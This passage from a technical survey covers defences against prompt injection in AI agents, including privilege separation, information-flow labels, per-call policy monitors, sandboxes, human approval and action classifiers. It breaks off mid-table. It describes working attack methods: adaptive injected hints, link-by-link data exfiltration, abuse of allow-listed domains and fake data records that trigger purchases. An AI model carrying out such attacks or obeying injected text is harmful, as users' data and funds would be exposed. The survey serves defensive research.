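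*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, by Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), closes this gap by letting the quarantined model return only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. Their bug-fixing agent can learn a bug's file, line number and type without reading the report. Their shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. No prompt injection succeeded against these agents or a third one for scheduling. A dishonest review can still get a 10, but the researchers treat false information as a separate problem.

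### 649 attacks replayed on OpenClaw

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, March 2026) tested a looser form of separation. The researchers started with 22,899 different attacks that had worked against older models in a public contest to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. On a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5-mini, 649 of the attacks (2.83%) still worked, and the researchers replayed these against three defended versions.

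One version split the agent into a reader, which could only read emails and store a summary, and an actor, which could send mail but received only the summary. Of 649 attacks, 2 (0.31%) still worked against this version. Another version kept a single agent but made it put its summary into fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items, and 92 attacks (14.18%) still worked. The third version combined both measures, and no attacks worked.

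Isolation clearly provided most of the protection, and the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance. But the design doesn't meet Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' requirement, because some of the fields hold free text that an attacker can influence. With both measures in place, injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries. A simple program checked the summaries for suspicious patterns but only recorded what it found, so the actor received them all. Part of the protection must therefore have come from the actor not following injected content it received.

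Replaying old attacks also limits what the experiment can show. The contestants wrote their injections for an assistant that both read and sent mail, so they had no reason to look for wording that would survive a summary and still work on a second agent. Cheng and Tsao did not test adaptive attacks, which would be designed to do this. Zero successes in 649 attempts suggests a true success rate below about 0.5%, but only for attacks like the ones in the collection.

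The comparison with the undefended agent is also uncertain. The attack success rate against that agent is 100% because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked on it once. Models often respond differently from one run to the next, so some of the 649 attacks would probably have failed on a second try even without a defence.

### What narrower agents give up

Stricter separation can make some tasks impossible. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured this on 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2 in *Twin Agent*. Bug reports count as untrusted text because strangers can write them. In one design, a quarantined model read the report but could send nothing to the model that edited the code. In the researchers' own design, the quarantined model could send hints of up to 100 characters, and a detector checked each hint.

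| Design | Bugs fixed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.2% | 97.0% | – |
| Separate models, no messages | 0% | 0% | – |
| Separate models, short hints | 62.5% | 0% | 4.7% |

Without messages, the editing model had to guess what was wrong, and it fixed nothing. Hints restored all of the lost performance, but they also gave attackers a way to influence the editing model. For the adaptive attack, the researchers searched for short hints that might get the editing model to carry out a malicious action, then added an injection to the bug report telling the other model to copy them. In a separate test, that model copied the hints every time. The editing model carried out the malicious action in 11 of the 232 tasks.

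When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked again, so its successes seem to have been partly luck. But an attacker who can submit many bug reports gets many chances to succeed. Longer hints helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more successful, and Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for hints of any length.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that better engineering will remove this conflict soon. They think it "unlikely that general-purpose agents can provide meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as agents and their defences rely on the current kind of language model. They advise developers to build agents for particular applications and to combine several patterns. Willison finds this realistic but notes that limiting what agents can do is "not a popular trade-off".

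Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at NVIDIA, explain in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that a harmless error can make a fixed plan fail. For example, an agent may have to plot last week's sales when the billing service has moved and its documentation still gives the old address. A useful agent would look up the new address, while one with a fixed plan may keep calling the old one. The planner could include a branch for this error, but it can't foresee every error. Debugging is even harder to plan in advance, because each failed test determines which file the agent should read or change next.

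They therefore want agents to revise their plans during a task. A second model would judge each revision from a structured description of the change, without seeing the text that prompted it. They accept that this rules out a complete guarantee. They argue that human assistants also fall for phishing emails, and that making attacks difficult is a reasonable goal.

Google has built a similar design into Chrome, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The model that plans the agent's actions reads web pages, so it is open to injection. A separate model sees only metadata about each proposed action and vetoes any that doesn't serve the user's goal. A web page can't address this second model directly, but an attacker may still get an action approved if it looks like part of the task.

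Xiang and colleagues also think that benchmarks make fixed plans look better than they are. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan or permissions partway through, and the built-in attacks are static, so the benchmark can exaggerate both utility and security. Even on AgentDojo, Hu and colleagues found that CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an undefended agent, although they allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual.

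The usability objection is much stronger for a coding agent than for a mail assistant. A short program can cover most of what a mail assistant's owner asks for, but a coding agent spends most of its time reacting to what it has just read.

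## How do labels on data enforce a security policy?

An agent that has to react to what it reads can't follow a fixed plan, but information-flow control can still limit what it does. The code around the agent keeps a record of what it has read by attaching labels to data. It copies those labels to any new data derived from the old, and checks them before each action. If the mail assistant has read a stranger's email, the code can stop it from paying anyone. If it has read the owner's bank letters, the code can stop it from writing to anyone who isn't allowed to see them.

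### Who may read it, and who could have influenced it

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the theory for ordinary programs. Most access controls of the time could check whether a program had permission to open a file, but not where the contents went afterwards. Denning therefore gave every piece of data a security class and specified which classes may flow into which. A result's class combines those of all its inputs, so copying or summarising data doesn't remove its restrictions.

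A confidentiality label can simply list the people who may read something. Suppose Alice and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol may read another. Only Bob may read a text drawn from both:

{Alice, Bob} ∩ {Bob, Carol} = {Bob}

The code can combine labels in any order and get the same result. Denning also showed that checking the combined label once is equivalent to checking each source separately, which keeps the enforcing code simple.

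An integrity label records who could have influenced the data. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report by K. J. Biba for the US Air Force, applied the rules for secrets in reverse. Instead of keeping secrets from people without clearance, its rules keep untrusted data out of anything that has to be reliable. For agents, two levels, trusted and untrusted, are often enough, and a summary that combines text from both levels is untrusted.

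Biba considered several ways to enforce this. The strict policy bars a program from reading anything less trusted than itself. The low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but its level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read, and from then on it can modify only things at that level or below. Biba warns that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can lock itself out of files it needs until it is restarted. A mail assistant under the same policy could lose the ability to send mail after opening one message from a stranger.

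### How FIDES tracks an agent's data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a Microsoft system called FIDES that tries to avoid this. They trust the user, the models and the descriptions of the tools. The attacker can change data that the tools fetch, and can see the effects of some tool calls. FIDES works as follows:

1. *Labelling.* Code around each tool gives its results an integrity label and a list of permitted readers. Parts of a result can have different labels, so an email's date may be trusted when its body is not.
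2. *Tracking the context.* The context starts out trusted and public, and takes on the label of whatever enters it. Nobody can reliably tell which words in the context led to a tool call, so the call gets the label of the whole context.
3. *Hiding.* If part of a result would make the context's label more restrictive, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The rest remains visible.
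4. *Asking.* As in the dual-model pattern, the model can have a quarantined model answer a question about a variable. The answer goes into a new variable and keeps the restrictions of the old one. The model can also require a fixed format, such as yes or no, which the software enforces by allowing only tokens that fit.
5. *Opening.* The model can open a variable and read it, but the context then takes on the variable's label. The label also records the answer's format, so a policy can be more lenient with a yes or no than with free text.
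6. *Checking.* Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy for that tool.

The policies combine two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call only if the model decided on it in a trusted context. The permitted-flow rule allows a call to send data only if every recipient may read that data. In the experiments, adding people to a calendar event had to satisfy both rules, but sending an email had to satisfy only one. If the model chose to send the email in a trusted context, the user presumably wanted it sent.

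The final check is a reference monitor, a small component that examines every action before it happens. According to MITRE's report, a reference monitor must cover every access, resist tampering and provably work as intended. The check in FIDES depends only on labels, so an attacker can't get past it with more persuasive wording.

### A malicious email about Project X

Suppose a user asks her agent to summarise her recent emails on Project X and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in her mailbox to an outsider. With FIDES, the request could proceed like this:

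1. The user's request enters the context as trusted text.
2. The model calls the tool that reads mail. Reading has no consequences for anyone else, so the policy allows it.
3. The bodies of the emails are untrusted. FIDES puts them in variables, and the context stays trusted.
4. The model has the quarantined model summarise the variables. It may try to obey the injection, but it has no tools. FIDES stores its answer as an untrusted summary.
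5. The model calls the tool for sending mail, with the manager's address and the name of the summary variable. It made this decision in a trusted context, so the check passes. The code fills in the summary and sends it.

The attacker may still have made the summary false or empty. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of untrusted mail.

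If the model had opened the emails, the context would have become untrusted, and the injection might have caused the model to write to the outsider. That call would fail the trusted-action rule, and it would also fail the permitted-flow rule because the outsider isn't a permitted reader of the user's mail. But the message to the manager could also fail if he hadn't received all the emails it drew on. Hiding the emails therefore keeps the policy from blocking the user's own request, as well as stopping the attacker's.

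### When the next step depends on the data

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same form of answer would solve it whatever the data is. The Project X request is an example, because the model can pass the summary along by name without reading it.

A task is data-dependent if different data would require different calls. For example, a user might ask the agent to read her three latest emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The model can't decide whether to create the event without learning something from untrusted text, and if it opens the emails, the policy will block it from creating the event.

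A fixed format limits how much untrusted data reaches the main model. For example, the main model can have the quarantined model check an email for a meeting request, and read only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the main model has the quarantined model extract the details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar. A sender can cause an unwanted event, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to forward the mailbox. The answer is still untrusted, so the policy has to make an exception for it.

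Some tasks don't reduce to a few fixed choices. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what the policy should prevent. About a fifth of the benchmark's user tasks are data-dependent, but the share is over 40% in banking and team chat.

### What the checks stop, and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a strong static attack and GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, AgentDojo counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that none were real. In some of these cases, the benchmark had counted a tool call that the agent attempted but the policy blocked.

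The result depends on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a real-world developer has no such list of attacks. The attacks have also become too easy to resist. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that all the models it evaluated resisted all 105 AgentDojo attacks even without policy enforcement. It adds that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences, so enforcement may still be needed against stronger attacks.

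FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer than the basic agent. These figures are differences in percentage points, averaged over AgentDojo's four settings, and the 6.3 applies only to o1. With GPT-4o, the difference was 23.7 points. The averages behind them, without attacks, are:

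| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

A developer deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare the first row with the last. Protection lowered the score by 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1. The stronger model, o1, was much better at working with variables it couldn't read. The tests didn't include fixed-format answers, because most of the tasks didn't need them.

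Hiding data can also lead a model to guess. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions but not their amounts. The model treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, which counted as a success.

### Asking the user less often

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES. Many commercial agents ask the user to approve every consequential action, and people who see too many requests start approving them without looking. An agent with labels needs to ask only when an action fails the policy check. The researchers therefore count approvals and report the share of tasks an agent completes without any.

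Their own agent, Prudentia, adds three things to FIDES. It tells the model the labels and policies so the model can plan around them. It makes the model justify opening a variable before doing so. It also lets the user endorse data, which means vouching for it so the context stays trusted. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten approvals.

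The researchers tested four agents on AgentDojo with GPT-5. The last column gives the total number of approvals for all the tasks an agent completed in one benchmark run, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Completed without approvals | Completed with approvals allowed | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks about every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic, with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
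| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

These gains depend on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and needed three times as many approvals. It also cost roughly four to ten times as much to run as the basic agent with labels.

On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But WASP has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and both are data-independent.

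Endorsement has a drawback that the number of approvals doesn't measure. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will catch malicious actions when asked to approve them. A user who approves ten actions one by one can see that the seventh sends her bank letters to a stranger, but if she endorses an email instead, she sees only the email and may miss an instruction hidden in it. The code will then treat the attacker's words as trusted.

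### Choices that give secrets away

Suppose the owner asks the mail assistant to check her latest bank letter, and to look at a debt-advice website if she is overdrawn. The web request contains nothing from the letter, but if the site's operator can tell who is visiting and why, the visit reveals that she is overdrawn. This is an implicit flow, in which a choice based on secret data reveals some of that data. One such choice reveals only a yes or no, but fourteen are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, because they have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible outcomes and there are only 10,000 PINs.

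FIDES's formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that for any given sequence of tool calls, changing the secret data would not change the public data. It doesn't cover what an attacker learns from seeing which sequence the agent chose. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because the stronger guarantee would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after a call that might read secrets. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that the gap matters most where data and control are interchangeable, as they are in an agent, and that attackers can make such leaks efficient.

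Denning had described the problem in 1976, along with a partial remedy by J. S. Fenton. While a program is inside a branch, everything it does takes on the label of the condition that led there. But labels that change only when an instruction runs can still miss a leak, as another of Fenton's examples shows. Here `a` is secret, and `b` and `c` start out public:

```
b = false
c = false
if not a: c = true
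if not c: b = true
```

If `a` is true, the third line assigns nothing, so `c` stays false and public. The last line then sets `b` to true, and `b` stays public because its condition is public. If `a` is false, `c` becomes true and secret. The last line assigns nothing, so `b` stays false and public. Either way, `b` ends up as a public copy of the secret. The leak comes from an assignment that didn't happen, so the system also has to consider the branch that doesn't run.

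Labels don't cover side channels either, such as how long the agent takes or the size of its network packets. Denning left such channels out of the model, and so did Costa and colleagues.

### Checking a whole plan before it runs

In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) apply this kind of advance check to agents. As in the code-then-execute pattern, a planning model writes the whole plan first. It uses a small language with six kinds of step and no arithmetic, so ordinary code can determine what every step depends on. The code works out the labels for both branches of every condition and rejects the plan if any tool call would break a policy. In the overdraft example, it would reject the plan if the policy allowed the web tool to receive only public data. The model can't revise a rejected plan, which prevents it from refining an unsafe one through repeated attempts.

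SPA also keeps labels on stored results. Suppose the agent reads an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planning model is given a description of the stored invoice but not its contents. When the plan retrieves the account number, the number still has its label from Monday. If that label is untrusted and the payment tool requires trusted data, SPA rejects the plan. FIDES's AgentDojo policy was looser here because it allowed a payment that the model had decided on in a trusted context, even if the account number came from untrusted text.

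The stricter rule is expensive. Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on their own version that splits each task over several requests:

| Benchmark | Utility without label checks | Utility with label checks | Attack success without | Attack success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

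The label checks rejected about half the plans on AgentDojo, mostly because an untrusted result would have reached a tool that required trusted data. The 0.2% is about two of 949 attacks. In two cases, the benchmark recorded a success even though SPA had rejected the plan.

Writing the plan first had already stopped nearly all of these attacks, so the experiment shows the drawbacks of the labels much more clearly than their benefits. The attack was static and mostly tried to inject instructions. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that it barely tests delayed attacks. It also provides little evidence about false account numbers, which the labels are meant to catch. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate trust requirements for each argument of a tool, or letting a value become trusted after an explicit check. An agent that pays invoices needs something like this, because the account number will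 nearly always come from someone else's document.

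## How should an agent's permissions be limited?

Checks based on labels need a record of where each piece of data came from, which many agents don't keep. Without one, a developer can still limit what the agent can do. Giving the mail assistant a credential for the owner's account doesn't set those limits. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

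### Two rules of thumb

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises against combining the three things that made EchoLeak possible: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The mail assistant has all three, because it can read the bank letters, anyone can email it, and it can send messages. If the developer removes any one, the thief can't get the letters.

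The assistant's owner would hardly want to give up its access to private data or its exposure to untrusted content, since she uses it to read private mail from other people. Willison thinks the third capability, sending data out, is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI restricted it in 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing network requests. Injections can still reach the model and make its answers wrong, but attackers have fewer ways to get data out.

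Developers can easily overlook a way for an agent to send data out. Claude's tool for fetching web pages was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so that an injection couldn't make it open an address containing a secret. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how a researcher used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. The researcher's website had a link for each letter of the alphabet, and the model spelled out the answers by following one link after another. This was an implicit flow, since the links were public and only the choice between them depended on secret data. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

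Meta's rule is partly modelled on the trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives three properties of an agent:

- A: it can "process untrustworthy inputs"
- B: it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- C: it can "change state or communicate externally"

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" covers three properties of an agent. It can process untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent must have no more than two of these properties within a session. If it needs all three and can't start a new session with an empty context, it shouldn't operate autonomously and needs, at a minimum, supervision through human approval or another reliable form of validation.

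Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the one in this example. Each way of complying leaves some risk or removes most of the assistant's value:

| Property removed | What the assistant may do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from people the owner trusts | A friend's hijacked account, or a stranger's text that a friend forwards |
| B | Work in a test mailbox without her real mail | Little risk, but little use to her |
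| C | Write only to trusted recipients, or after she approves the draft | False summaries, and drafts she approves without reading |

Telling the neighbour about the plumber requires all three properties, so the owner would have to approve the message or put the neighbour on a list of trusted recipients. The web search needs limits too, because a request to a website is also external communication. For a similar travel assistant, Meta suggests letting the agent open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, and none that it constructs itself.

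An agent may also change its combination of properties during a session. The mail assistant could look up plumbing firms first, then permanently lose its network access before it opens the mailbox. An injection from the web would still be in its context, but the assistant could no longer send the bank letters anywhere or write to the neighbour.

The trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who injects an instruction to delete the owner's mail doesn't need a way to receive data. Meta's third property includes changing state, which Willison (2025) welcomed in *New prompt injection papers*. But he objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", although untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can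 change only things that don't matter much. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it requires the developer to know in advance which systems matter.

Neither rule stops the swindler with the fake plumber's phone number, and Meta says its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an answer. Both rules are also coarse, because "can send messages" doesn't distinguish an assistant that may send one line to the neighbour from one that may send the whole mailbox to anyone.

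### Rules for each tool call

Finer limits require a program that examines every call. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it worried that a user might write programs to take control of it. The report found that designers had built existing controls to contain accidents, and that security added later was unlikely to work. Testing couldn't establish that a system was secure either. Every known team of hired attackers had succeeded so far, but if one failed, the system's security would still be unknown.

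Anderson's alternative was the reference monitor, and FIDES's label check is one example. Narisetty and colleagues use the requirements for a reference monitor as a checklist for agents. For example, the mail assistant must not be able to edit the file that contains the monitor's rules. The monitor must also be small enough to verify, so a second language model can't serve as the judge.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built such a monitor around tool calls. A policy is a list of rules, each of which names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. In plain form, a rule that lets an agent post Slack messages only to Alice looks like this:

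```
allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"
```

Ordinary code checks each call against the rules. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and the code blocks any call that no rule mentions. It then returns the reason to the agent so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

Nobody could write a policy by hand for every request, so a language model drafts one from the user's request before the agent has read anything untrusted. The model can also propose changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in one of her emails:

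1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent mail on the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read mail, look up her Slack name and post messages.
3. The lookup returns "alice", and the model narrows the posting rule to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection to forward the inbox to a stranger. If it fools the model, the model proposes a rule that allows sending email.

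The changes in steps 2 and 4 both come from text in an email, and Progent doesn't try to tell which of them is honest. It only checks whether a change gives the agent more power. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, checks this for all possible arguments. Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the agent's permissions, but changes that expand them, such as those in steps 2 and 4, need approval. The permissions can therefore only shrink between approvals.

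On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without lowering utility. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user. Most of the improvement on AgentDojo came from the first policy, which reduced the rate to 2.5% with updates turned off. Progent also helped models that were already fairly resistant, reducing the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

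A policy protects the user only if it is right. In most of the remaining failures on ASB, the model had allowed malicious tools because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong. It adds that hostile tool results may lead an update to loosen a policy. The solver detects any loosening, but somebody must still reject the bad changes. Progent also can't stop attacks that use only permitted calls or that only change the agent's answer.

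Anderson's warning about adding security later applies less to agents than to the operating systems of 1972. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, so a developer can monitor those calls without rebuilding the agent. But one version of Progent, which runs as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools, can't check calls to tools built into the agent.

### A second test, on a smaller model

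In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that also wrote the policies. They used the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, combined them with all the attackers' goals, and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack was written with Progent in mind. It described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the policy. The table shows the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded:

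| Setting | No defence, static attack | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

With the protection in place, average utility under the static attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because the model had to write and update policies. In the office setting, utility fell from 56.3% to 28.5%, although no attacks had succeeded there without the protection. Shi and colleagues saw no such loss with GPT-4o, which suggests that the small model wrote poor policies.

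The adaptive attack did worse than the static one on average, which is evidence of the attack's weakness as much as of Progent's strength. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording meant for the policy-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the injected instructions. They tried only one handwritten template on one weak model, and they didn't use gradients or restrict the attack to calls that the policy already allowed. They therefore say the result is consistent with monitors being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't prove it. Shi and colleagues had tried three other adaptive attacks, including AgentVigil, and these raised the success rate only slightly.

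### Sandboxes and allow-lists

Rules about a tool's arguments don't work well when the tool is a command line. A coding agent usually needs to run Python, but a rule that allows Python allows any program written in it, including one that uploads the user's files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules to allow shell commands in advance, and many of those rules were this broad.

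A sandbox confines an agent's commands, and any programs they start, to certain files and network connections. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, describe a growing focus on this kind of containment. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Claude Code's sandbox sends all outgoing traffic through a program on the user's machine, which blocks connections to any host that isn't on an allow-list. If an injection gets the agent to run a malicious script, the script faces the same restrictions, though it can still damage files inside the sandbox.

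The sandbox's own code can contain mistakes. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes one in Anthropic's sandbox software. A policy that listed no allowed domains should have blocked all network access, but the software didn't enforce the network restrictions properly. This was the opposite of a fail-safe default, and Anthropic has fixed it.

An allow-list can also help an attacker even when it works as written. Vulners' 2026 advisory *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes a flaw in the agent's tool for fetching web pages. The tool's list of approved hosts included a popular site where anyone can publish AI models. Because the list named the whole site, the tool could open an attacker's pages there without asking the user. An injection could therefore leak the user's data through a site the developer had approved for the user's convenience. The advisory lists versions up to 2.1.163 as affected.

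Willison describes a similar case from January 2026 involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Its allow-list included Anthropic's servers, where anyone, including an attacker, could have an account. Researchers got the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's account.

In both cases the list controlled which company's computers received the data, but not who could read it there. A developer can reduce this risk by approving particular pages or accounts instead of whole domains. Willison also advises giving coding agents credentials only for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing the credentials.

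### What human approval catches

Meta's rule and Progent both leave some decisions to a person. When a person reviewed Progent's initial policy and every expansion of it, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. But Shi and colleagues assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would never let the agent send money without restricting the recipient.

Real users are less careful. Claude Code's users approve 97% of the requests for permission they see, according to Anthropic. That alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the requests are probably harmless. A better test is what people do with a dangerous one. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also ran the classifier from its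 auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user, on the same commands:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is consistent with approval fatigue, though testers who click quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

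The testers were working on someone else's project in a test environment, so they may have cared less about damage than they would on their own machines. Anthropic also published the study to justify making auto mode the default. But even if real users caught such commands three times as often, they would still miss more than half of them.

People do pay attention to some approval requests. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the plan rejections must reflect ordinary disagreement about how to do the work, but they show that people read plans. Progent's approval requests may also be rare enough to get attention, since only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. The mail assistant's developer could likewise let it search freely and require the owner's approval only when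 it tries to write to someone new. The request should show the recipient and the attachments, because those are what she can judge.

Replacing the person with a classifier avoids fatigue, but brings back the weaknesses of model-level defences. Auto mode's classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the study. It also missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened it against some of them. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 injection scenarios, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier because, as in Anthropic's browser tests, the attackers had practised on an older model, and only 0.09% of attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even without auto mode. In the same test, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex reduced the success rate of attacks on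 GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but wants more independent evidence about prompt injection. Suppose a package's instructions say to download some files before running the tests, and the program that downloads them also steals data. He doubts that any reviewer could catch this, because each command would look like normal development work. He prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

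## What can an attacker still do inside a well-designed system?

Suppose the mail assistant can make payments, and its owner asks it to pay the plumber's latest invoice. She doesn't know his account number, so the assistant searches her mailbox, finds the number in an email and pays, as planned. The thief gets the money if he has sent a fake invoice in the plumber's name, even though the assistant followed her request. Blocking every payment that depends on a tool's output isn't a solution because, as *APEX* (2026) points out with a similar example, the user authorised the agent to look the number up.

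*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow from data flow. Control flow is which calls an agent makes, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is what goes into those calls and conditions. The code-then-execute pattern on its own protects only the control flow.

### Text that passes for trusted data

The owner might tell the assistant to take the number only from an email sent by the plumber's own address. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed how an attacker can get past such a condition when a model applies it. They divide what an agent reads into trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates itself, and untrusted data, which an attacker can write. A single email record contains both:

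```
{"sender": "plumber@example.com", "subject": "Invoice", "body": "Thank you for..."}
```

The mail service fills in the sender, so the researchers count that as trusted. Whoever wrote the email chose the subject and the body.

The paper gives a formula for each of two attacks in which an attacker adds text to the untrusted data. An instruction injection succeeds if the model's output is almost the same as if that text had been part of its instructions. An agent data injection succeeds if the output is almost the same as if the text had been part of the trusted data. In that case, the model continues with the user's task but relies on false information.

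The thief could write an email whose body imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with the plumber's address as the second sender. A parser would still read this as one email. The format above, JSON, uses quotation marks and braces as delimiters to show where each part begins and ends. The tool puts a backslash before any quotation mark in the body, so a parser treats the mark as ordinary text. A language model doesn't apply that rule mechanically, so if a passage looks like a second email, the model may answer as though there were one.

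A fake record can work even when its punctuation imitates the real data poorly. On GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded in 41.8% of JSON test cases with escaped quotation marks and in 38.8% with dollar signs in their place. Completeness mattered more. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complete fake records succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of cases, but loose fake fields in only 11.8–20.0%. The models therefore seem to respond more to the overall shape of a record than to its exact punctuation. On web-page data, where the attacker could copy the real delimiters, the attack succeeded in 33.3–100% of cases.

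Choi and colleagues also made the attack work on products in use:

| What the attacker writes | What the agent does | Products |
|---|---|---|
| A review that lists a fake "Read More" button under the real "Buy Now" button's number | Places an order while summarising reviews | Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity, Nanobrowser |
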